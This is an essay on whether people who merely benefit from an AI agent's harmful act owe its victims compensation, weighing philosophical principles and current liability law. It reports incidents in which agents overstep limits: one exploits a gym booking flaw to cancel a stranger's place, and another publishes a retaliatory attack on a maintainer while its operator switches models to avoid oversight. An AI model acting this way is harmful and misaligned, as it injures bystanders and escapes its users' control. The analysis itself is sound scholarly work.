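# Should those who merely benefit from an AI agent's harmful act have to pay for it?

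## What is the question, and what does it mean merely to benefit?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. People use agents to manage email, keep calendars and make bookings, and firms give them larger jobs, often without anybody checking each step. Now and then an agent harms an outsider in a way that nobody chose, and somebody else gains from it. People who ask who should compensate the victim usually consider first those who built the agent or put it to work, but they could also consider those who gained. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued about whether someone who innocently profits from a wrong owes anything to its victim, mostly in debates about preferential hiring, colonialism and climate change. AI agents raise a new version of the question, which is whether people who gained from an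 agent's harmful act, without deciding on it or causing it, should have to pay the person it harmed.

A small incident at an Australian gym involved most of the people relevant to this question. In April 2026 a Melbourne man named Andrew wanted a place in a pilates class that was often full, so he used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people give tasks to an AI model through WhatsApp. His ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes what happened. The agent first got round the gym's rules and booked him into classes months ahead. Andrew then wondered whether it could also move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class. It was able to do so because the booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. The agent removed the first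 person on the list and reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to reverse the change, but according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the attempt produced only an error message, and the stranger lost their place.

ABC News in Australia first reported the story on 10 August, relying largely on Andrew's own account. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which led many readers to doubt him, as Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* noted. He has also deleted his original blog post about what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, still issued a notice on 11 August. It described the removal the agent carried out as an unintended way of achieving what the user had asked for, one that he "didn't explicitly approve". Andrew may have embellished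 some details, but this report is concerned with how the people in the story stand to one another. There may soon be many more stories like it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) raised the prospect of billions of agents acting for people, each able to exploit whatever loopholes it finds.

Journalists wrote about Andrew, about the agent and about the person who lost a place, but said little about the rest of the queue. When the first name disappeared, the people in second and third place each moved up one. Neither had asked for anything or, as far as anyone knows, had heard of the agent.

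On the ordinary understanding, someone benefits from an event if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. A better position in a queue does that only if it changes who gets in. If one place in the class came free, it would go to the person who had been second, and Andrew would get nothing from his agent's work. If two places came free, the person who had been third would benefit, since the person in second place would have got in anyway. Exactly three places would have to come free for Andrew to get a class he would otherwise have missed. The published accounts do not give the number of places, so the person who gained from the agent's act may well have been someone with no connection to it.

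That stranger would be a *mere beneficiary*: someone who gains from a harmful act without having done, ordered, foreseen or been able to prevent it. Andrew never ordered the cancellation and, by his account, never wanted it, but he is more than a mere beneficiary because he set the agent the task of getting ahead of other people in a queue. By then he also knew that it had already broken the gym's rules once on his behalf. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks how he could have been more responsible, given that he had only asked for a gym appointment. That seems fair about his first request but much less fair about his second. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be involved, and such a rule would have stopped the cancellation.

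### The people around an agent

Suppose a florist asks an AI agent to find 500 roses at a wholesaler that has sold out. The agent discovers that it can cancel other buyers' orders, so it cancels a rival shop's order for 800 roses and takes 500 for the florist. The wholesaler's system offers the other 300 to the next buyer on its list, a hotel, which buys them for less than it would have paid elsewhere. The rival shop cannot supply a wedding and has to refund the couple.

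The *developer* is the company that built the model. (Andrew's agent had two kinds of developer, because Anthropic made the model and other people made the software through which it acted.) The *deployer* is the person or firm that sets an AI agent to work, in this case the florist. The *user* is whoever gives the instruction, perhaps an assistant in the florist's shop. Andrew was both deployer and user. An *investor* owns part of the florist's or the developer's business and takes a share of the profits. The florist's *customers* get roses they would otherwise have gone without. The hotel had no dealings with the florist or the agent, and is a *bystander who gains*.

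These labels do not settle who is a mere beneficiary. The hotel is one, and so are customers who knew nothing about how the florist found the roses. An investor with a few shares in a pension fund probably is too. An investor who sat on the florist's board and pressed for the agent to run unsupervised is not, because that person could have prevented the harm. Deployers will seldom qualify, since they usually decide what an agent may access. But in some cases even the deployer may have lacked the control and knowledge that blame requires, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

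Most discussion of who should pay leaves out mere beneficiaries. In the gym case, The Next Web considered blaming the user, the developers of OpenClaw, the company behind the model, and the gym that left its system open. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists as possible payers a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Everyone on either list is there because they did, or failed to do, something that contributed to the harm, not just because they gained from it.

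### Choosing, accepting and receiving

A person can get a benefit more or less actively, and the difference matters a good deal. Andrew *chose* his benefit by asking to move up. A person *accepts* a benefit if they know it is on offer, could turn it down, and take it. The person who had been second in the queue only *received* a benefit, because she moved up to first while she was asleep.

Lawyers already attach consequences to acceptance. Legal Guide's *Voluntary Acceptance* describes a rule that someone who freely accepts goods or services that are clearly not a gift must generally pay a reasonable sum for them. It distinguishes this from merely giving someone benefits they didn't ask for. The two are easy to confuse in the hotel's case. The hotel accepted 300 roses at a stated price and paid that price, but it merely received the gain that came at the rival shop's expense, without knowingly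 accepting it.

Receiving a benefit is the hard case for philosophers. The political theorist Daniel Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, defends the view that people can acquire obligations "through merely receiving, rather than soliciting or accepting, benefits", and he grants that many reject it. He argues that a fair test of the view needs a beneficiary who is innocent when the benefit arrives. Otherwise some other fact about her, such as having helped the wrongdoer, might explain the duty.

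Someone who benefits innocently at first may not remain innocent. Suppose the gym writes to the woman who had been second and explains why she is now first. She did not choose to receive the better place, but if she keeps it after that, she does so by choice. Butt stresses this because he thinks passively refusing to give something up can be a way of taking advantage of a wrong. Knowing why she is first makes her answerable for her choice, but keeping the place is wrong only if she has a duty to give it up, and the two sides disagree about whether she does.

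Some writers define innocence more narrowly. *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, a 2020 talk by the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward, limits the innocent to people who neither sought the benefit nor were meant to have it. This would exclude anyone the wrongdoer was trying to help. Suppose Andrew had asked his agent to get his sister into the class as a surprise. He would have meant her to benefit, but she would have done, ordered and foreseen nothing. The definition above counts her as a mere beneficiary, which seems right because she has no more control over other people's aims than over their acts.

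### Blame, liability and remedial duty

"Is she responsible?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ for a mere beneficiary. To *blame* someone is to hold it against them that they acted badly. *Legal liability* concerns what a court can order them to do. A *remedial duty* is a duty to put a harm right, and it can exist without blame. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase from the carousel because he misread the label in poor light is not to blame, but he should still give it back.

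Moral duties also differ from legal ones. Butt gives the example of someone who promises to stand on one leg for an hour. They may well be obliged to try, but nobody may use force to make them. He therefore separates whether a beneficiary ought to pay from whether the state should make her pay. One could think that she ought to pay but that the state shouldn't make her, for instance because courts would be bad at measuring what she had gained.

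None of these notions fits the agent very well. "Only a legal person can be liable at law", the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News about the gym case. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, an AI agent in most countries cannot own property or make contracts in its own right, so any liability for its acts has to fall on some recognised person or company. This rules out making the agent pay, but it does not settle who should.

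Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, starts with two familiar ways of coming to owe someone something. If I promise to trim your hedge, I owe you a trimmed hedge, and if I set fire to it, I owe you compensation. The woman in the queue made no promise and caused no harm, but that alone doesn't show she owes nothing. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues that victims may be owed compensation even when the harm was justified as the lesser evil, and that the duty to pay need not fall on the person who did the harm. If that is right, who caused a loss and who should bear it are separate questions.

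A payment can also be measured in two ways. *Disgorgement* means giving up a gain, so the amount depends on what the payer received. *Compensation* means making good a loss, so the amount depends on what the victim lost. Suppose the hotel saved $200 on its roses and the rival shop lost $1,500 on the wedding. If the hotel disgorges its gain, it pays $200 and the shop is still $1,300 short. If it compensates the shop, it pays $1,500 and ends up $1,300 worse off than if the agent had never acted, although the hotel itself did nothing. The gain can also exceed the loss. If the hotel had instead resold the roses at a $2,000 profit, compensation would leave it with $500, while full disgorgement would take $500 more than the shop had lost.

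### Two claims about who should pay

The *beneficiary pays principle* is the claim that innocently benefiting from a wrong can by itself create a duty to help repair the victim's loss. Butt does not hold that every such benefit creates a duty. He has in mind cases where, for example, the wrongdoer is dead or has no money and so cannot put things right. Butt also holds that the beneficiary should not end up worse off than if the wrong had never happened, and that she need not pay more than it takes to repair the loss, so she owes at most the smaller of her gain and the victim's loss. For the hotel, that is $200, or $1,500 in the version where it made $2,000.

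Other statements of the principle differ in strength. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) says that people who benefited from an injustice "may incur a duty to redress the victim" even if they were not at fault. In Bazargan-Forward's stronger version, the duty is enforceable and "directed", meaning that the beneficiary owes it to this victim in particular and could not discharge it by giving the money to a good cause.

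The *benefit-and-burden principle* is the claim that whoever takes the gains of a risky activity should bear the losses it causes to others, even if nobody did wrong. The law professor Michael Duffy (2024) applies a similar idea to AI, writing that the corporations which have profited most from its development should also be responsible for its costs if things go wrong. The amount owed depends on the loss, so a florist who made $400 from the roses would owe the rival shop the full $1,500. The reasoning is that the florist runs the agent week after week for profit, so it should also bear the losses from bad weeks.

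The two principles therefore apply to different people. The benefit-and-burden principle probably doesn't cover the hotel, because the hotel got lucky one morning and it would be odd to say that it takes the gains of running AI agents. The florist's shareholders do take those gains, even the ones who have never heard of the agent, so the principle seems to cover them. The beneficiary pays principle covers the hotel only if somebody wronged the rival shop, and it is not obvious that anybody did. The florist asked for roses, but it was the agent that cancelled the order, and many people would deny that software can wrong anyone.

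## When is there really no decision-maker to hold responsible?

If the florist pays the rival shop for the ruined wedding, there is little reason to make the hotel pay. The case for making beneficiaries pay therefore depends largely on how often an AI agent's victim has nobody else to turn to. People say "nobody is responsible" about different situations, which the example of the roses can help distinguish.

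Suppose the florist chose a well-reviewed agent, asked it for 500 roses and told it to leave other people's orders alone, but it cancelled the rival shop's order anyway. In this case, nobody decided that the shop should lose its roses. Suppose instead that the wholesaler's records show only that an agent on a rented server cancelled the order. Somebody set that agent going, and may even have wanted to hurt the shop, but the shop cannot find out who. Or suppose the florist admits to having ordered the cancellation but has just gone bankrupt, so the shop knows whom to blame but still gets nothing.

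Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, compare an unknown culprit to whoever dropped the chewing gum you have just stepped in. That person did something wrong and deserves a telling-off, but is long gone. In a responsibility gap, there is no culprit to find. Better records might lead the shop to an unknown owner, and insurance might pay if the owner is bankrupt, but neither would give the shop someone to blame in a responsibility gap.

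"Nobody decided" is ambiguous, because the florist did not decide to cancel anyone's order but did decide to use an agent, to give it access to the wholesaler's system and not to check each step. Philosophers who disagree about responsibility gaps mostly disagree about whether earlier decisions like these are enough to make someone responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

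1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they could control the course of events that led to it and could foresee where it might lead.
2. A system that learns and chooses its own steps can do things that nobody who built or used it could control or foresee.
3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for some of the harms that such systems cause.

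It seems fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. We hold a chief executive responsible for bad results because she could have decided differently, but we don't hold anyone responsible for the weather. Three cases, each giving a soldier less control, illustrate the claim about learning systems. A soldier who kills a suspect with a working pistol is responsible for the death. Suppose instead that a faulty drone identifies the wrong man and the soldier, relying on it, gives the order to fire. Most people would hold the soldier less responsible, as Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge. If the soldier also hands over the decision to fire, it may seem that no responsibility remains.

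Lauwaert and Oimann think it makes no sense to hold something responsible unless praise, blame or punishment can affect it, and none of these can affect today's machines.

In this argument, being responsible means being a fit target for blame or punishment. So even if the argument is sound and nobody is to blame for the cancelled roses, somebody may still have a remedial duty to pay for them.

### Which premise is wrong?

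Lauwaert and Oimann deny that responsibility requires control. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. They argue that she is still responsible because she knew she might have a seizure, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and got in anyway. In their view, someone is responsible if they helped cause the harm, made a considered choice, and knew or should have known what might follow. The owner of a self-driving car meets these conditions. She knows that cars sometimes hit people, even though she cannot predict when hers will.

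The example is persuasive partly because the driver took a risk she should not have taken. Suppose her doctors had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure. Many people would then pity her more than blame her, even though she knew there was some risk. A florist who picked a good agent and gave it sensible instructions is like the driver with medical clearance. Andrew, who asked his agent for a second favour after it had already broken the gym's rules, is more like the reckless driver. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that the careful driver is responsible too, because on their account a person can be responsible without deserving punishment. But knowing that someone is responsible in this sense does little to settle who should pay.

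Another reply is that choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is itself a decision with foreseeable risks. An army officer who hands a child a gun is responsible if the child shoots civilians, even though the officer didn't choose the targets. Some of the lawyers who contributed to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, argued similarly that because everybody now knows agents do unexpected things, those who build and use them have arguably foreseen the unexpected and accepted the risk. On this view, responsibility still requires foresight, but the agent's unexpected acts meet that requirement.

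Courts do not usually require anyone to have foreseen exactly how a harm would come about, as long as the *type* of harm was foreseeable. In an example from IMDA's working group, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial losses. By the same reasoning, the florist could have foreseen that a buying agent might cost other buyers money, even if she never imagined it cancelling their orders.

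Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. If foreseeing that "something may go wrong" is enough, the requirement excludes no one. The working group saw this problem and thought foreseeability would probably remain an issue unless the harm was specified more narrowly. A sensible middle position is that the florist should have foreseen interference with other orders but not, say, the leak of a hospital's patient records. What counts as foreseeable will also change over time. After the gym story, it is harder to claim surprise when an agent removes a stranger from a queue.

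A few writers would let claimants sue the machine itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship directly if its owners are out of reach, and a court can have it seized and sold, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious or to blame. They suggest that courts could treat some AI agents in a similar way and seize whatever money the agent runs on. This approach requires only a legal target, so it could apply even if machines cannot be morally responsible. It would help the rival shop only if the agent had something worth seizing.

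Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but they doubt it would matter much. We hold people responsible partly to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer can do that by repairing the system. We also do it to affirm the victim's worth, and a funeral can do that even if nobody is to blame. These are fair points about punishment, but repairing the agent doesn't compensate the rival shop for the $1,500 it has already lost.

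### Many contributors, and agents that set one another off

When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors had gone to sleep, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Lauwaert and Oimann use the disaster to illustrate the "problem of many hands". Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. They insist that this is not a responsibility gap.

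AI agents make that difficulty worse because they may choose which other agents to work with. Anita Srinivasan, then a master's student in law, described the arrangement in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. A coordinating agent splits up a request and passes the pieces to specialist agents, often from other companies. Company X's agent may call on company Y's, which calls on company Z's. No human picked that combination, and the deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf. If the harm comes from how the agents interacted and nobody recorded what passed between them, the victim can hardly prove a case against any one firm.

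In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a laboratory setting where the agents had email accounts and could message one another. Unsafe practices spread from agent to agent. Yet the agents seldom started anything without a human prompting them, partly because the scheduling software kept failing. The experiment therefore supports the worry about agents affecting one another more than the idea of harm with no human behind it.

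Even when several parties contribute to a harm, there may be no one to hold responsible if they all took reasonable care. Suppose the hotel also used an agent. The florist's agent repeatedly reserves and releases roses, the hotel's agent reacts to each release, and together they confuse the wholesaler's system until it drops the rival shop's order. Neither agent would have done any harm alone, and both owners might have acted sensibly. The hotel is no longer a mere beneficiary, because it unknowingly helped cause the loss, but a victim without good records might never learn that it did.

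### An operator without a name

A well-documented case of an agent with an unknown operator began in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched his background and published a 1,100-word attack on him.

For six days nobody admitted to running the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called it untraceable and used its public activity records to work out what it had done. It had been active for 59 hours without a real break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but could not tell whether someone had instructed it to hit back.

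The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. In a statement that Shambaugh published in a later post on The Shamblog, the operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

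Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it or prompted it by hand. Outsiders cannot do much better without the operator's name or private logs. When the operator is unknown, the victim is unsure whom to pursue and whether anyone decided to cause the harm.

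Even if the operator's story is true, the operator chose to set the agent loose on other people's projects, told it not to ask before replying and left it running for six days after the attack. On Lauwaert and Oimann's account, those decisions could well be enough for responsibility. The operator stayed unnamed but may not have been impossible to trace. Shambaugh had clues about the operator's location and chose not to share them because he did not want a witch hunt. A court might also have been able to order the companies involved to hand over account details.

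Somebody may also have profited from the affair. Within two hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, someone had created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency. Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely to be behind it than the operator.

### Whom the law already names

A victim's most obvious claim is usually for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed it. In May 2026, IMDA's working group tested such a claim on an imaginary case that closely resembles the story of Andrew's pilates class, which newspapers reported three months later. Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her details, which are on a cloud provider's server that is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server. The provider loses money, and strangers whose data leaks out suffer identity theft. Alice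 had told the agent to check with her before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact, but noted that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

The victims would struggle at almost every stage of a negligence claim. A court might doubt that the company behind the agent owed a duty of care to strangers, since that comes close to a duty to the whole world. Alice's precautions look reasonable, and the company may have tested its product properly. Hacking a server also seems far from what anyone would expect a personal assistant to do. The group accepted that everyone might have taken reasonable care and the hack could still have happened.

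The law also has rules of "agency", which make one person answer for what another does on their behalf. These rules assume that the representative is a legal person, which an AI agent is not. The group discussed adapting them, for example by treating a deployer as having authorised the agent's acts, but chose to focus on contract and negligence. If an agent does as it was told, a court can attribute the act to whoever gave the instruction, but this is much harder once the agent departs from its instructions.

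Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defense successfully (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Air Canada had tried a similar argument after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

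The enacted text of AB 316, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence about causes and foreseeability, which business groups had feared it would also exclude. It also allows evidence that someone else was more at fault, and the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. A florist in a Californian court therefore could not argue that the agent caused the harm by itself, but she could argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and in a hard case the two arguments are similar. Srinivasan points out that the law also doesn't settle which of several companies should pay when their agents acted together. It does not apply to the hotel, which neither built nor used the agent.

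The European Union has gone further, but only for some kinds of harm. It has had rules on compensation for damage from defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products, meaning they are liable without proof of fault, and products now include AI and other software. Victims can claim for losses including psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

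Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many have left it late. When the law firm Reed Smith reviewed their progress in *EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

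The directive would do little for the rival shop. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent is defective and injures someone, but not for lost money. Someone who loses a wedding contract will generally still have to prove fault.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal before it became law, and no replacement is currently in force. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash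 over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that his colleagues disagree on whether to do so.

Singapore has not changed its law either, and IMDA's paper contains no policy recommendations. Most of the working group thought that existing law could deal with many cases, although victims would often struggle to prove them. If an agent caused a truly unforeseeable type of harm, the group accepted that there might be nobody liable. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to leave the loss with the victim. The group thought it relevant, among other things, whether those who bear the risk are also those who benefit.

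A victim who finds the right defendant may still not be paid. IMDA's group worried that companies with more bargaining power would use their terms of service to shift the risk to ordinary users. In the imaginary case, the company's terms made Alice responsible for whatever her agent did. Such terms do not bind strangers, who can still sue the company if they have a case against it. But if their only good claim is against Alice, she may have far too little money to cover their losses. Victims may also go unpaid because the agent's owner has died. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue, even after learning who started it.

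### The cases that remain

Under the law as it stands in December 2026, a victim may still go unpaid in at least these cases:

- Everybody took reasonable care, the agent caused a type of harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee, and no rule of strict liability covers the loss.
- Several companies' agents produced the harm together, and no surviving record allows the victim to prove a case against any of the companies.
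- The operator is anonymous, and the victim cannot trace them at a reasonable cost.
- The victim knows who is responsible, but that person is dead, bankrupt, too poor to pay or beyond the reach of the courts.

A claim that is merely too small to be worth a lawsuit does not belong on this list. If suing the florist for $1,500 costs too much, suing the hotel for $200 will hardly be worth it.

The demand on a beneficiary also differs between the cases. If the operator is bankrupt or in hiding, somebody may well have wronged the rival shop, and the hotel would be paying in that person's place. If everybody took care, the hotel would not be paying in place of a wrongdoer, and the shop may not have been wronged at all.

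## Why might someone owe anything just for having benefited from a wrong?

The case for making the hotel pay looks strongest if the florist ordered the cancellation and has since gone bankrupt. Even then, the hotel only bought flowers, so anyone who thinks it owes the shop the $200 has to explain why.

Butt defends what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, that people and groups "can come to possess obligations to lessen or rectify the effects of wrongdoing" by others "through benefiting, involuntarily, from the wrongdoing in question". Because the claim is only that they "can", the principle is true if even one innocent beneficiary has ever owed something for this reason alone, and it leaves open whether the hotel does. The obligation is to repair the effects of the wrong, and Butt does not claim that keeping a benefit that came from a wrong is wrong in itself. So if giving up the $200 would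 do nothing to undo the wrong, his principle gives the hotel no reason to do so.

### The peacock

You and your neighbour both have large, unruly hedges. While you are away, she hires a topiarist to cut hers into the shape of a peacock, and leaves out £1,000 and a note with instructions. An enemy of hers swaps the note for one describing your hedge. The topiarist follows it, so your neighbour has lost £1,000 and still has an unruly hedge, while you have a peacock-shaped hedge that you didn't pay for.

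You happened to want one. Before leaving, you wrote to the same topiarist offering her £1,000 for the same job, but you forgot to post the letter. When you get home, you are delighted. Somebody knocks, and you open the door with the cash in an envelope, expecting the topiarist. It is your neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the money.

Butt adapted this case from one that the philosopher Robert Fullinwider invented to show that the beneficiary owes nothing. Butt's additions remove most of the excuses for refusing. You cannot complain that you would rather have kept the money, because you had already decided to spend exactly that sum on this. Even so, Butt reports that some people in his audiences find it obvious that you should hand over the envelope, while others strongly deny it.

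Some people who think you should pay might be reacting to the letter, which looks a little like an agreement to buy a peacock. Butt therefore offers a version without it. You had no plans for your hedge, but when you come home you mistake the peacock for your neighbour's and think you would gladly pay anything under £2,000 for one like it. The victim can also be a stranger who lives some distance away, in case neighbours owe each other special consideration. Without the letter or any tie between neighbours, it is hard to see what could explain a duty except that you benefited. But some people will feel less sure that you owe anything as each detail is removed, which would suggest that their judgment depended partly on those details.

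### Condemning a wrong and keeping the proceeds

Butt's own explanation is about consistency. You presumably think the enemy should not have swapped the note, because of what it did to your neighbour. You can now undo that harm without ending up worse off than if the enemy had done nothing. If you refuse, Butt wrote in 2007, "the refusal undermines the condemnation". He later compared this to telling a child that you are sorry a bully wrongly threw her ball over your fence and that she ought to have it back, and then refusing to return it.

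Butt thinks that people can take advantage of a victim by keeping a benefit they didn't seek, as well as by seeking one out. Keeping it may be less bad, just as failing to prevent a robbery is less bad than committing one.

The ball is not the best example, because it still belongs to the child and you would have to return it even if the wind had blown it over the fence. Butt has a better case, in which the victim never owned what the beneficiary gained. Four people farm separate plots on an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others grow 200 each. One of these three secretly diverts an underground river to water her own land. The plan goes wrong, ruining her crop and one neighbour's but doubling the other's to 400 kilos. The culprit then kills herself. The victim will die without 200 kilos, which either the hard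 worker or the beneficiary could spare. The hard worker could spare them more easily, but Butt thinks it would be objectionable to make her provide the food when the beneficiary has 200 extra kilos because of the same act that ruined the victim's crop.

That seems right, but we might also ask the third farmer first if her extra crop had come from lucky rain, since she did no work for it. The case shows that having gained can affect who should help, but it is less clear that the wrong behind the gain matters. Butt's appeal to condemnation needs a wrong to condemn. He suggests that people may also have reasons to give up gains from losses that were nobody's fault, but says that this would need a different rationale.

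Butt's argument may also cover too much. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, imagine a man who runs into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb. He meets a woman there, and they build a very profitable business together. They can sincerely condemn the bombing and still keep all the profits. Butt would probably reply that his principle covers only the "automatic effects" of a wrong, whereas the profits also depended on the partners' later choices. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but consistency alone does not explain why it falls there, since the partners could also make the world a little more like one in which the bomb never went off by giving up their profits.

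### Does keeping the gain prolong the harm?

Barry and Wiens think that benefiting from a wrong never creates a duty by itself. They hold that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something, as a beneficiary, if and only if getting and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. We have fairly strict duties not to contribute to wrongful harm. Someone who keeps what a victim has a claim to leaves that claim unmet, and so helps the harm continue even though she had no part in starting it. She therefore has to put it right.

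Suppose a thief steals John's car, gives it to an unsuspecting Susan and disappears. Susan has to return it. She would also owe John if the thief had kept John's car and given her his own old one, because John has a claim to the value he lost. But if the thief sells John's car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, she can keep the money. She has still benefited from the theft, but John no longer has an unmet claim. This is good evidence that benefiting from a wrong is not enough to make someone owe anything.

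A beneficiary can also prolong a harm by gaining from an unfair practice. In a law firm that holds women back, perhaps no woman can say that a particular promotion should have been hers. Barry and Wiens still think that the men who were promoted owe the women something, at least until the firm compensates the women and stops discriminating. The duty can be demanding. They argue that a man who learns about the discrimination just as he is offered a promotion should turn it down, even if he gets a reputation as a troublemaker and another man takes the job.

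Their account also explains why some people who profit from a wrong owe nothing. If John's car is stolen and he buys a replacement from Susan, she makes a sale because of the theft, but she doesn't owe him his money back. If the rival shop had bought emergency roses from a third florist at an ordinary market price, that florist could likewise keep the profit.

The hotel's case is harder to classify. If the wholesaler had accepted the rival shop's order, the shop had a claim to 800 roses from the wholesaler, but perhaps not to any particular roses, let alone to the money the hotel saved by buying some of them. Barry and Wiens discuss a similar case, in which one company takes over another and shuts it down, and a third company picks up the customers. They say people will disagree about whether the third company owes anything because they disagree about what claims the victims had. This is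 a fair diagnosis, but it leaves most of our question open, because we can't tell whether the hotel is sustaining a harm until we know what the shop has a claim to. The same is true of the peacock. Your neighbour has a claim against her enemy, but people dispute whether she also has a claim to the value in your hedge.

Another of their cases shows how easily the answer can shift. A thief steals Wanda's car, so she misses a job interview and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. Wanda had no right to the job, but Barry and Wiens suggest that everyone may have a claim that others not stop them from taking part in a fair hiring process, in which case Brent should at least agree to new interviews. If Wanda has a claim that broad, the rival shop could argue that it had a claim to a fair chance at the wholesaler's roses.

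### Why pay this victim rather than another?

Even if the hotel should give up its $200, it could give the money to someone who needs it more than the rival shop does. Duus-Otterström illustrates this difficulty in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017). Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who is innocent, and vanishes. Meanwhile, someone unconnected to them robs David of $100. Bob, Clare and David are about equally well off. If Clare is going to give up the money, why should she give it to Bob instead of tossing a coin between Bob and David?

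One answer depends on what Ada was trying to do. It is bad when unjust plans succeed, and righting a wrong includes defeating the plan behind it. Suppose Ada wanted to spite Bob by giving his money to Clare, the person he likes least. Clare could defeat the plan to make her richer by giving the money to anyone, but she can defeat the plan to make Bob poorer only by giving it to Bob. Duus-Otterström points out that this argument works only if Ada had both aims. If she just wanted to give Clare a present and took Bob's wallet because it was nearest, Clare could defeat the plan just as well by paying David.

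This condition raises a problem for one of Butt's variations on the peacock case. He imagines that your mother swapped the notes specifically to benefit you, then disappeared without leaving any assets. He thinks it would be very hard to justify simply keeping the money, and many people who were unmoved by the original case may agree. But if your mother had nothing against your neighbour, you could defeat her plan by giving £1,000 to charity. In the original case, the enemy wanted to hurt your neighbour and had no interest in you. Paying your neighbour would defeat that plan, but so would a payment to her from anyone else. So neither version gives you the full reason that Clare has to pay Bob.

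Barry and Wiens doubt that a wrongdoer's intention to benefit someone matters much in itself to what that person owes. In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match so that Steffi Graf could become world number one again. They find it implausible that Graf owed Seles more than the other players who gained from Seles's absence did. They suggest that when intention does seem to matter, we may be assuming that the beneficiary was close to the wrongdoer or knew about the plan.

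An argument based on the user's plans will seldom help victims of AI agents get money from bystanders. Even a florist who tells her agent to cancel the order is not trying to get the hotel cheap roses. The argument would be stronger if someone used an agent to ruin one shop so that a friend's shop would prosper.

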